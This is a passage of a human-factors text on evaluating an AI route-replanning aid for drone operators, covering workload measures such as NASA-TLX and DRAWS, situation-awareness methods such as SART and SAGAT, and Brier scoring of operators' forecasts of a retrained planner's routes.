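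The operator would still not know where the aircraft was going. The checking program guarantees only that the planner chooses a route the limits permit in that situation, and they may permit routes both north and south of a radar. An operator who remembers Tuesday's northern route may tell another unit that the airspace to the south will be clear on Thursday, and be wrong without any breach of contract. Tighter limits would make the aid more predictable but would also leave it less to decide. If they permitted only one route in each situation, the aid would in effect be version A, and training would not change its choices.

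Operators could in principle catch a surprising route at level 3, since nothing happens without their approval. But they would face the problem Bainbridge described, in which a person monitoring a machine can judge only whether its decision looks acceptable. An operator supervising three aircraft, with a radar ahead of one of them, may have no better plan and approve the machine's for that reason alone. The table of PACT levels includes the operator's right to refuse, but that right is of little use to someone who cannot tell a good route from a bad one in the time available.

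Evaluators therefore need different tests for whether a planner stays within its limits and whether operators can predict what it will do. Engineers can test the first without an operator, by running an updated planner through thousands of recorded situations overnight and counting the routes that break a limit. To test the second, an experimenter has to ask operators to predict the planner's route before it appears on the screen. Predictions collected before an update don't show how well the same operators would predict routes after it.

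## Mental workload

Mental workload is the demand that a task makes on a person's limited mental capacity. An operator who has to judge a proposed route while supervising three aircraft needs spare attention. Designers measure workload because two operators may complete the same search with the same result, even if one works comfortably and the other has no capacity left to deal with a second radar.

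Researchers have never agreed on an exact definition of mental workload. Cain's 2007 survey for NATO, *A Review of the Mental Workload Literature*, quotes five definitions. They differ on whether workload is the capacity a task uses, the effort a person puts in, or a forecast of what else the person could take on.

Workload is different from task demand, effort and stress. When the radar comes on, every operator faces the same task demand, which is to choose one new route before the aircraft gets too close. The workload is higher for a novice, who has to think about each step, than for someone who has done it a hundred times. Effort is what the operator puts in, so it can fall while demand stays high, for example if a tired operator accepts the first route on offer. Stress is a response to pressure or threat, and it can rise when the operator has nothing to do, for example while waiting to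 hear whether an aircraft has survived.

Researchers measure workload through ratings, performance on a second task, physiological signals, and predictions based on an analysis of the task.

### A worked NASA-TLX score

The best-known rating scale is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland developed at NASA's Ames Research Center in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates six aspects of it on a scale that can run from 0 to 100. The operator also compares the aspects in pairs, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the task's workload. An aspect's weight is the number of times the operator picks it.

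| Aspect | What the operator rates | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking and perceiving required | 70 | 5 | 350 |
| Physical demand | Physical activity required | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | Success, from good (0) to poor (100) | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | How hard the operator had to work | 55 | 3 | 165 |
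| Frustration | Irritation, discouragement, stress | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | | 15 | 865 |

The weighted score is 865/15, or about 58. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the "raw" score, the plain average of the six ratings, which here is 265/6, or about 44. Both scores mix demand with effort and stress, which are separate in the theory.

### The dispute over the weights

Hart and Staveland wanted to reduce the variation between people's ratings, which arises partly because people mean different things by workload. The weights adjust for this, but they can also change the score when the ratings stay the same. If the operator gives the same six ratings after an update to the route planner, but now regards frustration as the most important aspect and mental demand as the second least, swapping those two weights lowers the score from 58 to 47. Cain raises this problem for any comparison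 between different tasks, and thinks it more sensible to expect each person's weights to stay much the same from task to task.

Weighting the NASA Task Load Index ratings may not be worth the effort. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, analysed ratings from 716 simulator missions by 20 F/A-18 pilots, who had set their weights before flying. A plain average of five ratings, without physical demand, ranked the missions in almost the same order as the full weighted score (a rank correlation of 0.97). With only mental demand, temporal demand and frustration, the correlation was 0.76. Some of this agreement is inevitable because the short scores reuse ratings from the full one. The study therefore gives good reason to drop the weights, but it does not show that either version tracks workload.

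Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, argue that the combined score has no mathematical meaning in either version, because ratings may only put experiences in order, without equal steps between them. Suppose one aid gets 50 for mental demand and 50 for frustration, while another gets 20 and 70. The averages are 50 and 45, so the second aid looks better. But if the step from 50 to 70 feels twice as large as its 20 points, the 70 should count as 90. The second aid's average then rises to 55 and the first aid looks better, although the order of the ratings is the same. Experimenters can avoid the problem by reporting the six ratings separately, which is also more informative.

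Despite this, the scale remains popular. According to *Synthetic TLX* (2026), it was used in nearly a tenth of the papers at CHI 2024, the main conference on human-computer interaction. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* reviewed CHI papers on workload, ran a validation experiment, and found severe drawbacks in both the scale and the way researchers apply it.

### British scales and the search for an overload limit

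British defence laboratories produced several workload scales of their own. On the Bedford scale, from the Royal Aircraft Establishment, pilots choose one of ten descriptions of how much spare capacity they had. On the Defence Research Agency Workload Scales (DRAWS), from a forerunner of DERA, people rate the demands of taking in information (input), thinking about it (central) and responding (output), as well as time pressure. Each DRAWS scale runs from 0 to 100, but people may go above 100 if they felt overloaded.

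DRAWS suits the replanning aid well. An operator who plans by hand must enter waypoints, which is an output demand. With version C, the trained planner, the output rating should fall, but the central rating may rise if the operator has to work out why the planner chose its route. Averaging the ratings could hide these opposite changes. However, Cain found no information on whether anyone had validated the scales.

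DRAWS also has a predictive model, Prediction of Operator Performance (POP). Analysts enter ratings for single tasks, and the model estimates the load when an operator does several at once, treating interference between them as a random process. It predicted ratings well in a selection of laboratory studies, but nobody had validated it in the field when Cain wrote. Such models are useful before a control station exists, because a designer can find out on paper that the operator will be checking a route when the ground commander calls. Engineers retrain version D between missions, which can make a task such as "check the proposed route" harder, so the ratings entered into the model may go out of date. *Synthetic TLX* proposes using simulated agents to predict the ratings people would give a task before anyone tries it.

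Designers would like to know the workload score at which operators start to fail, but nobody has found one that holds across tasks. One early predictive method added up the visual, auditory, cognitive and movement demands of simultaneous tasks and treated any total above a limit as overload. Cain calls that limit "rather arbitrary". Ratings also depend on the other tasks in the trial. In experiments that Cain describes, people who saw only easy tasks overrated the hardest of them, and people who saw only hard tasks underrated the easiest. A score of 60 in a trial with one aircraft may therefore reflect a different workload from a score of 60 in a trial with five.

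Time sets a natural limit on workload. If tasks take 90 seconds and the operator has 60, the ratio of time required to time available is 1.5, and the operator cannot complete them all as planned. The operator may postpone a radio call or settle for a rougher route, so the ratio does not predict which task will suffer.

### Second tasks and physiological signals

Experimenters can measure an operator's spare capacity by asking them to keep up the main task and recording how well they manage a second one. The best second task is one that already belongs to the job. If the operator takes four seconds to answer the ground commander in quiet periods and nine during replanning, replanning is probably using more capacity. An artificial task, such as tapping a rhythm, may distract operators or change how they work. They may also ignore it, as many did in an airline simulator study that Cain reviews.

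Physiological signals are continuous and need no answer from the operator, but each has several causes. Heart rate responds to exercise and emotion as well as to thinking. People tend to blink less when they are taking in a lot of visual information and more when they are holding things in memory. The pupil generally widens with mental work, but under overload it can stop responding or narrow. In the airline study, most of these signals were disappointing, while ratings and measures of flight control did better. Sensors have improved since then, but *Systematic review of neurophysiological assessment techniques and metrics for mental workload evaluation* (2025) still found no unified framework for defining and assessing workload.

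The methods often disagree. An operator can report low workload while the second task suffers, or keep up performance through extra effort that shows only in the ratings. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) discusses two kinds of solution, operational and representational. Broadly, an operational approach treats workload as whatever a useful scale measures, while a representational one looks for a real quantity behind the measures. The operational approach may be enough for an acceptance trial if the scale predicts something that matters, such as missed radio calls.

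### When the measurement controls the machine

Some adaptive machines use these signals to decide when to help, as the Cognitive Cockpit's pilot monitor did with brain, eye and heart recordings. The software infers a bodily state from a sensor's reading of a heartbeat or a voltage on the scalp. It then infers that the person's workload is high, and finally that they are about to fail and would do better with help. Each step can go wrong. An operator whose heart is racing may be anxious but still able to plan a route, and a sudden takeover would then make things worse.

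Version B of the replanning aid relies on far fewer inferences, because it reacts only to unanswered alerts. Those inferences could still be wrong, since the operator might have been talking to the ground commander and decided that the alerts could wait.

Another problem is that help changes the state that triggered it. Suppose an aid switches on when estimated workload is above 65 and off when it is below. An operator at 80 gets help and drops to 50, so the aid switches off, the workload returns to 80 and the cycle starts again. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) warn about such oscillation in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*. They recommend combining signals from the operator with information about the task and its context, and their design for a controllers' assistant also uses short-term forecasts of demand.

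Another remedy is to set two limits, for example switching the aid on when workload rises above 65 and off when it falls below 30. The aid then stays on at 50. This works only while the 35-point gap between the limits is larger than the 30 points the aid takes off the operator's workload. If engineers retrain the aid so that it takes off 45 points, an operator at 70 will drop to 25, lose the help and return to 70, so improving the aid brings the oscillation back even with the same limits.

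The same loop can mislead an evaluator. If help arrives whenever a noisy signal peaks, the next reading will tend to be lower even if the help is useless, because extreme readings are usually followed by more ordinary ones. An experimenter can allow for this by giving a second group help at the same moments, regardless of their own signals, and comparing the two groups.

### The work of checking

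A planner that saves the operator from drawing routes also gives them routes to check. Suppose planning by hand takes 90 seconds, checking a proposal takes *c* seconds, and the operator rejects a fraction *p* of proposals and then plans by hand. The average time per route is:

*c* + 90*p*

If a check takes 30 seconds and the operator rejects one route in ten, the average is 39 seconds, less than half the time without the aid. If an update makes the routes unfamiliar, so that a check takes 75 seconds and the operator rejects one in five, the average rises to 93 seconds and the aid no longer saves time.

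Operators can check less. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example of when a full check is worthwhile. The check took 27 minutes and an undetected error wasted 600, so checking saved time on average if the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5 per cent. The reviewer was an AI model, which checked either everything or nothing in 96 per cent of cases, so the result does not show how people behave. The same arithmetic applies to people, but they need an error rate to use it, and the operator of version D may know last month's rate but not today's.

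Software engineers interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) said their work had shifted from producing code to verifying and justifying what an AI had produced. One said this had not eased their cognitive load, because they were accountable for the result and had to read it line by line.

Better displays do not necessarily make checking more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) report three studies of people verifying the work of AI agents. With a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve.

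A low workload score can mean that the aid supports the operator well or that the operator has stopped paying attention. To tell these apart, an experimenter could plant ten flawed routes in a simulated mission. If two operators both rate their workload at 25, but one catches nine of the flawed routes and the other catches two, the aid is supporting the first operator well, while the second may have stopped paying attention.

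Averaging workload over time also hides short peaks. A task with eighteen minutes at a workload of 30 and two minutes at 95 averages 36.5, which looks easier than a steady 40. The Boscombe Down scale, which QinetiQ staff designed for flight tests, captures such peaks by recording the greatest effort and how long it lasted. In early trials of the scale, test pilots tolerated a short spell with no spare capacity better than a modest demand that lasted for most of the task.

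Work can also move from the operator to someone who doesn't fill in the workload questionnaire. If version D saves the operator ten minutes per mission, but an engineer spends forty minutes reviewing recordings before each update, the squadron has more work than before. HFI covers how many people a system needs, so a project should consider the engineer's time as well as the operator's rating.

### Experiments with AI assistance

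*Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) reports the experiment closest to the ground station. Its 24 participants controlled a swarm both by teleoperation and through a "shepherding" interface that relieved them of low-level control. Average raw NASA-TLX scores on a 21-point scale were 11.87 with teleoperation and 9.66 with shepherding. The effect size was large, with a partial eta squared of 0.590, which means that the interface explains 59 per cent of the variation in ratings that remains after removing stable differences between people and the effects of the other conditions. The reduction was consistent across participants but covered only about a tenth of the scale.

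*A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026) is similar in design to the replanning aid. Participants monitored a simulated drone mission with and without AI guidance and rated mental demand, effort and frustration. They did not rate temporal demand, which is a questionable omission for a task that involves responding to prompts as a mission unfolds. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports a pilot exercise in which four air force image analysts rated the workload of writing a report by hand. These ratings are a baseline for a later comparison with AI, so the exercise cannot show whether AI helps.

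Studies of everyday tasks have used much larger samples. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 people in total, using short tasks such as adding 27 and 56. One study randomly assigned people to work alone or with a chatbot. Average effort ratings on a seven-point scale were 2.36 alone and 1.74 with the chatbot, but the times, 94 and 86 seconds, did not differ significantly. On the easier tasks, the chatbot made people ten seconds slower. The ratings support the conclusion that the work felt easier, but not that the chatbot saved time.

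In another of the studies, people chose whether to use the chatbot, and those who used it reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99). Perhaps people turned to it when they found a task hard. A trial that lets operators choose when to use an aid could make a helpful aid look harmful for the same reason.

Medicine has the most evidence from real workplaces. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) reviewed 21 studies covering 2,885 people. Software that drafts notes from a consultation had the best results. In a pooled analysis of two studies, it lowered ratings of effort by 1.29 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.42 to 2.16). The estimated reduction in mental demand was also 1.29, but its interval ran from a reduction of 3.64 to an increase of 1.07, so the result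 is compatible with no benefit.

Other tools did worse. A sepsis warning system in a children's emergency department raised NASA-TLX scores from 43 to 57 among 40 clinicians and nurses. Radiologists who used AI to read prostate scans reported no significant change in workload, although their average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes. Drafting tools do writing that clinicians would otherwise have to do themselves, whereas alarms give them an extra task, which may explain much of the difference.

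One of the note-taking studies, *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, had a fairly strong design. Forty clinicians worked one clinic session with the software and one without, in random order, and rated effort, mental demand and temporal demand after each. Gong and colleagues list a fall in the combined score from 221 to 118 and describe it as 60.7 per cent, but those figures give 47 per cent, which is still large. However, the clinicians knew when they had the software and may have expected it to help. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of emergency departments that also found lower ratings, acknowledges this possibility and adds that the work may have shifted from writing to catching subtle errors in the drafts. None of the 21 studies in the review used a validated instrument to measure the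 burden of catching those errors.

An evaluator of version D needs to compare one trained partner with another, but few of these experiments do so. *NestRL* (2026) does, using a cooking game in which each participant played two rounds with each of two AI partners that differed in their training. Participants rated one partner lower on average for mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and found it more adaptive. Ratings can evidently reflect a difference that comes from training alone. However, participants met each partner as a separate agent, whereas an operator may not know that an overnight update has changed the planner.

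Comparing scores before and after an update also assumes that a rating means the same thing both times. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) tested a similar assumption, that programmers' NASA-TLX ratings relate to their performance in the same way with and without AI. The relationship differed significantly only for physical demand, where high ratings went with worse performance without AI but not with it. For mental demand, the estimated ratio between the two relationships was 1.29, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.34 to 4.87, so the link between mental demand and performance could be several times stronger or weaker with AI than without it.

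## Situation awareness

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. An operator with a low workload may still lack it, for example by not noticing that a second aircraft is short of fuel. The term probably began as aircrew jargon, and by the late 1980s designers of military cockpits had made situation awareness one of their main goals.

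### Endsley's three levels

At a NATO symposium in 1989, Mica Endsley, then at the American aircraft company Northrop, presented what became the most widely used definition of situation awareness. AGARD, NATO's advisory group for aerospace research, published her paper in the proceedings, *Situational Awareness in Aerospace Operations* (1990).

At level 1, a person perceives relevant things in the environment, such as a new radar symbol on the map and a fuel reading of 40 per cent. At level 2, the person understands what these things mean together, which is that the radar covers the second aircraft's path and a detour would use most of its spare fuel. At level 3, the person projects what will happen next, for example that the aircraft will have to turn for home before searching the northern third of the area.

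Endsley kept awareness separate from decisions and performance. A pilot may understand a situation perfectly and still not know what to do, and even the best-trained pilot can make the wrong decision with incomplete information. Attention and working memory limit how much anyone can keep track of. In Endsley's example of a fatal lapse, a pilot concentrates on defeating a missile and succeeds, but flies into the ground. Experienced pilots partly get around these limits by recognising familiar patterns.

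If she is right, an operator who knows more of the relevant facts should usually outperform an equally skilled one who knows fewer. The evidence broadly supports this. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance, though some of that association may exist because good operators are good at both.

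In Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness*, the proceedings of a 1995 conference, Charles Billings of Ohio State University warned that blaming an accident on lost situation awareness is circular if the accident is the only evidence that the crew lost it. Measuring awareness separately, before anyone knows the outcome, avoids this problem.

Billings also adopted a distinction between ideal, attainable and actual awareness. Ideal awareness would match the real situation exactly, and attainable awareness is the best that a perfect observer could achieve with the available information. If operators fall short of what is attainable, better training or a clearer display may help. If attainable awareness is too low, operators need information that the system does not provide. Version C of the replanning aid has the second problem, because the screen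 does not show why it chose a route.

### Awareness as a property of the whole system

In 1998 Henrik Artman and Christer Garbis argued that a team's awareness is spread over its members and their equipment, as Paul Salmon, Neville Stanton and colleagues recount in *Situation Awareness Measurement*. Stanton, Salmon and others at the HFI Defence Technology Centre developed this idea into a theory of distributed situation awareness, in which each person and device holds the information that its own part of the work requires. These pieces of information need to be compatible but need not be identical. The system works well if each piece reaches whoever needs it in time. To study a system this way, analysts interview and observe its operators, then draw a network of the knowledge in use and mark who or what used each item at each stage.

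The two accounts lead to different expectations. Suppose the screen goes blank and the operator can recall the fuel state of only one of the three aircraft. On Endsley's account, this is a weakness that will sooner or later affect decisions. On the distributed account, it may not matter, because the display normally holds the fuel figures and an alert will flag a low one. Suppose instead that the operator knows everything about the aircraft, but the ground commander has moved troops into the search area and the message is stuck in a queue. An analyst using the distributed account would look at the broken exchange. Endsley would also say that the operator lacks a necessary fact, but an experimenter who asks only about the aircraft will not find that out.

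Endsley has made the main objection to the distributed account, which is that a map can store a radar's position without being aware of anything. She also denies that her own account requires everyone in a team to know the same things. She defines team awareness as the degree to which each member has the awareness their responsibilities require. A more practical objection is that a network diagram describes how information moved but gives no score for comparing two control stations.

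Supporters of the distributed account reply that they are describing what a system does with information, which does not require a map to have a mind. They add that focusing on individuals encourages investigators to blame the last person in the chain for not knowing something that never reached them. This is a good reason to study the whole chain after an accident. But when equipment fails, the operator has only what they remember, so evaluators have reason to measure individual knowledge too. How much recall evaluators should require depends on how likely the failure is and how much time the operator would have to recover.

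### How Taylor built SART

Robert Taylor of the RAF Institute of Aviation Medicine, who later worked on the Cognitive Cockpit, started from what aircrew meant by situation awareness rather than from a theory. His paper for the 1989 symposium describes interviews with 84 aircrew.

Taylor developed the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART) from test aircrew's descriptions of situations in flight where awareness was high or low, such as losing sight of the leader while flying in formation through cloud. He kept 29 of these scenarios, showed them three at a time to 15 other aircrew, and asked what two of the three had in common that the third lacked. This produced 44 dimensions, such as whether a pilot had many things to attend to or few. Statistical analysis of ratings showed that many overlapped, so Taylor reduced them to ten, in three groups. After a task, the operator rates each dimension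 from 1 to 7.

The table gives invented ratings for a ground station operator before and after a software change that automates some of the operator's tasks without notifying them.

| Group | Dimension | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand on attention | Instability of the situation | 4 | 2 |
| | Complexity | 5 | 3 |
| | Variability (how many things are changing) | 5 | 3 |
| Supply of attention | Arousal (alertness) | 5 | 5 |
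| | Concentration | 5 | 5 |
| | Division of attention | 4 | 4 |
| | Spare mental capacity | 4 | 4 |
| Understanding | Quantity of information | 5 | 5 |
| | Quality of information | 5 | 5 |
| | Familiarity | 5 | 5 |

Taylor combined the groups with a simple formula:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Before the change, understanding is 15, demand 14 and supply 18, so the score is 15 − (14 − 18) = 19. Afterwards demand falls to 8, and the score rises to 15 − (8 − 18) = 25. The operator appears more aware but understands the situation no better. Even if understanding fell to 10, the score would be 20, one point higher than at the start. Taylor's version uses the average rating in each group instead of the total, but the score still rises, from 4.8 to 6.8.

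The rise follows from how Taylor thought about awareness. He believed that knowledge of the important relationships in a situation mostly determines awareness, and that spare attention keeps this knowledge up to date. His first suggestion for improving awareness was therefore to reduce demand, partly by automating "unwanted workload". This makes sense if operators use the spare attention to watch the aircraft, but an operator whose mind wanders may give the same ratings. In his 1995 paper for the conference that Billings addressed, Taylor acknowledged that the formula might need revision when demand is so low that operators become bored or complacent.

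Endsley objected that SART mixes awareness with workload. Taylor replied that researchers can look at the three groups separately, and that anyone who first defines awareness narrowly and then accepts only evidence that fits the definition is arguing in a circle. He also reported that the combined score accounted for some 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in performance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.63. However, his original data give a reason to keep the groups apart. When 24 Tornado pilots rated decisions in six scenarios, their overall ratings of awareness correlated 0.42 with understanding, but only 0.04 with demand and 0.08 with supply. (Among navigators, all three groups correlated with awareness.)

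The separate groups can be informative. In one of three trials that Taylor ran with Stephen Selcon, 18 student pilots had to work out how to recover an aircraft from an unusual attitude. They rated their understanding lower when the attitude first appeared in the unfamiliar format of a head-up display than on a familiar type of instrument. A combined score could have hidden this difference if the demand ratings had fallen too.

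### Checking answers against the facts

Endsley objects to any self-rating because people do not know what they have missed. Pilots may report perfect awareness while an enemy aircraft is directly behind them. Their ratings after a mission may also depend on how well it went.

Her alternative, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), tests what people know. The experimenter stops a simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays, and asks the operator questions at all three levels, such as where the second aircraft is, whether it has enough fuel for a detour, and which aircraft will reach the edge of the search area first. The experimenter then compares the answers with the simulator's records.

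Some of the evidence for SAGAT is impressive but comes from very few people. Salmon and colleagues cite a study in which four fighter pilots took part in two sets of simulated missions, and their scores in the two sets correlated at 0.92 to 0.99. In another study, pilots who could report an enemy aircraft's presence during a freeze were three times as likely to shoot it down later. The second study is better evidence of validity because it connects pilots' answers to a later event.

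Freezes interrupt the work and are hard to arrange outside a simulator. American infantry researchers tried to avoid them by questioning soldiers who had just "died" in an exercise. Those soldiers may have died because they had poor awareness, so the researchers also considered "killing" people at random and questioning them, though both methods remove participants from the exercise.

Real-time probes measure awareness without freezing the simulation. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), devised for air traffic control, the experimenter telephones the controller and asks a question such as which of two aircraft is higher. The time the controller takes to pick up the phone indicates workload, and the time to give a correct answer indicates awareness. The displays stay on, so a controller who has forgotten the altitudes but knows where to look can still do well. This suits the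 distributed account, in which the display is part of the system's awareness. The drawback is that a question about altitude makes the controller look at altitude, which can change the awareness being measured.

Experimenters can also test awareness by staging an event that an aware operator would have to respond to. In one flight simulator study, airline crews overheard radio messages suggesting that another aircraft was still on the runway where they were about to land. A crew that broke off the landing had clearly understood the messages. But many crews first asked each other or the controller about them, and a crew that did nothing might have heard the messages and doubted them.

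### How well the methods agree

Scores on SART and SAGAT mostly do not correlate, which suggests that the two measure different things. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which brings together 14 systematic reviews and 38 measurement tools, reports that a few studies found moderate correlations between SART and methods based on questions, but most found no significant ones. It concludes that SAGAT has the most extensive evidence of validity, though it is awkward to use. All of the paper's evidence on the validity of self-ratings comes from a 2020 review by Endsley, who invented SAGAT, so a comparison by someone with no stake in either method would be useful.

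Some studies in that review found that SART scores rose with workload, as measured by the NASA Task Load Index. This is odd because higher demand lowers the SART score, but people who work harder may also report more alertness and concentration, which raise it. At least one recent experiment found the opposite when it measured awareness with a factual question. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) had people operate unmanned vehicles on an inspection task, and awareness fell by about 20 per cent as workload increased.

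SAGAT has had poor results too. Bogg (2022), in *Improving Human Autonomy Teaming Efficacy Through a Voice Communication Interface*, ran three experiments in which people managed simulated air traffic with a software agent. Voice messages from the agent had largely positive effects on performance and decisions, but SAGAT scores were unusually low throughout and mostly contradicted those results. Bogg questioned the validity of SAGAT and of the theory behind it, and recommended measuring awareness by the quality of decisions.

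There are at least two other explanations. The participants may have left details on the screen because they could look them up, so SAGAT correctly recorded that they had not memorised them. Or their decisions may have been good because the agent's advice was good. Bogg found that a human voice encouraged people to adopt the agent's recommendations. A person who accepts every recommendation from a reliable agent can make excellent decisions while knowing very little, so decision quality is a doubtful measure of awareness whenever a machine gives advice. Planting flawed recommendations, like the flawed routes in the workload example, would help to distinguish awareness from acceptance of the agent's advice.

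### What command systems need

The measures described so far mostly suit one person at one workstation. Salmon and colleagues reviewed 17 techniques for the harder case of military command systems, in which people and computers at several sites exchange information. They were partly concerned about friendly fire, which, by the count they cite, caused 9 of the 24 British casualties in the 1991 Gulf War.

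The review required a technique that could measure awareness at several sites at once, cover both individuals and the team, and work in real time. None of the 17 techniques could do all of this, and all focused on individuals. A freeze technique, for instance, would have to stop a headquarters, its vehicles and its foot patrols at the same moment. The review recommended combining several methods, perhaps performance measures, an adapted freeze technique, ratings after the trial and ratings by expert observers.

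Combining methods is sensible, but evaluators still have to decide what to conclude when the results disagree. If the operator of the ground station rates their own understanding at 18 out of 21 but answers only half the SAGAT questions correctly, averaging the two results would hide the most important finding, that the operator is overconfident. One technique in the review, the Quantitative Analysis of Situational Awareness (QUASA), tests for this directly by asking participants to judge whether statements about the situation are true or false and to rate their confidence in each answer.

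### Questions about a machine that has learned

A machine teammate is part of the situation, so the operator needs to know what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023) predicts that awareness will become harder to measure as military systems use more automation and AI. For the four versions of the replanning aid, how hard awareness is to measure depends on the question asked.

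| Question to the operator | A: fixed rules | B: adaptive rules | C: trained, then frozen | D: retrained between missions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the second aircraft? | Right or wrong | Right or wrong | Right or wrong | Right or wrong |
| Why did the aid choose this route? | Check against the rule | Check against the rule | No agreed answer | No agreed answer |
| Which way will it go around the next radar? | The operator can work it out | The operator can work it out | The operator may have only a probability | As for C, and the probability may change with an update |

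Questions about an aircraft's position work equally well for all four. Questions about reasons, which belong to Endsley's level 2, need an answer key, and nobody has one for C and D. The developers' best guess would be an unreliable key, because an operator who disagreed with it would not necessarily be wrong.

Version B has a different problem, which is that measuring awareness can change what the aid does. A telephone call from the experimenter may keep the operator from answering alerts for long enough to trigger a takeover. A freeze just before the thirty-second limit may prevent one by reminding the operator to answer the alerts when the simulation resumes. Experimenters should compare how often B takes over in missions with and without questions.

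Recent experiments with machine partners already include simple questions about the future. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people answered questions five times in each trial about their perception, comprehension and projection of each robot vehicle's situation, scoring one point for each correct answer. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) measured two kinds of knowledge separately. Each participant answered 48 SAGAT questions, on things like the positions and health of the person and the agent, and then took a quiz on what the agent would do in given scenarios. Separating the two is a good idea because someone can know exactly where the agent is without knowing what it will do. But the quiz had only three questions, so it could distinguish only four levels of understanding.

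### Scoring an operator's forecasts

Marking a prediction right or wrong discards useful information. If two operators both predict that the planner will go north, and one is almost certain while the other is nearly guessing, they get the same mark. A better method is to ask for a probability before the route appears and score it by its squared error. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) gives the formula, known as the Brier score, for *N* forecasts:

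*B* = (1/*N*) Σ (*f*<sub>i</sub> − *o*<sub>i</sub>)²

Here *f* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. An operator who gives an 80 per cent chance that the planner will go north scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it goes south. An operator who answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

The score gives operators no reason to exaggerate their confidence or to hide it. If the planner goes north with probability *p*, the expected score for a forecast *f* is:

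*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)²

The last term is zero only when *f* equals *p*, so an honest and accurate forecast gets the best expected score. For a planner that goes north in 70 per cent of the situations that look alike to the operator, the results are:

| Operator's forecast of a northern route | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.25 |
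| 100% | 0.30 |

An operator who is certain that the planner will go north does worse than one who admits having no idea, even though the planner usually goes north.

Because version C is repeatable, the 70 per cent reflects both the planner and which situations the operator can tell apart. Suppose C goes north whenever the aircraft has more than half its fuel. An operator who notices this might forecast 95 per cent in those cases and 5 per cent in the others, and would get a Brier score of 0.0025 instead of 0.21. The Brier score reflects both calibration, which is how closely forecasts match how often the event happens, and discrimination, which is whether forecasts are higher when it happens than when it doesn't. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses these terms for AI agents that state confidence in their own answers.

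With version D, the method can measure how much of a problem comes from the operator's outdated expectations. Suppose that on Tuesday D goes north around 90 per cent of radars of a certain kind, and the operator has learned to forecast 90 per cent. The expected score is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. After an update, D goes north around only 30 per cent of them, but the operator still forecasts 90 per cent on Thursday. The expected score is now 0.3 × 0.7 + (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.57. Of the increase of 0.48, the planner's less regular behaviour accounts for 0.12 and the operator's outdated forecast for 0.36. A warning that the planner had changed, even one without details, could have removed most of this increase, because a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25.

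To separate the two parts, the experimenter has to know how often D goes north. Engineers can estimate this by running the updated planner through recorded situations. The operator's side is harder to measure because it takes many forecasts. For the planner that goes north 70 per cent of the time, the average score of an operator who correctly forecasts 70 per cent has a standard error of about 0.06 after ten forecasts. That is larger than the 0.04 difference in score between this operator and one who always says 50 per cent. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 84 forecasts. An experimenter could collect these outside the mission by showing the operator a series of paused situations, but the operator would then have more time to think than in real use.

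Asking operators about more than the next route may also help. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), a paper on predicting the behaviour of AI reasoning models, includes questions about how consistent a model's answer would be across repeated runs and how sensitive it would be to a change in the input. An operator who has seen one flight could answer similar questions, such as whether the planner would still have gone north if the radar had been five kilometres further west. Engineers can get the correct answer by moving the radar and running the planner again. These questions can partly substitute for the missing answers about reasons, because an operator who can predict the effect of such changes knows something about what the route depends on.

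### Whether a machine can share awareness

Researchers increasingly write about awareness that people and machines share. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) holds that older machines had no awareness to share with their human teammates, but that AI agents can now contribute their own. It presents a model in which the person and the agent each understand the situation and act on the same environment. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) also starts from team awareness but is more cautious, because researchers developed the idea for human teams and for systems more predictable than today's AI agents.

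Experimenters can ask a machine the same factual questions they ask the operator, without settling whether it is aware in the way a person is. Gonzalez and colleagues considered using SAGAT in this way on a computer model of human thinking. Correct answers would show that the model held the relevant information in a usable form, which is enough for most engineering purposes.
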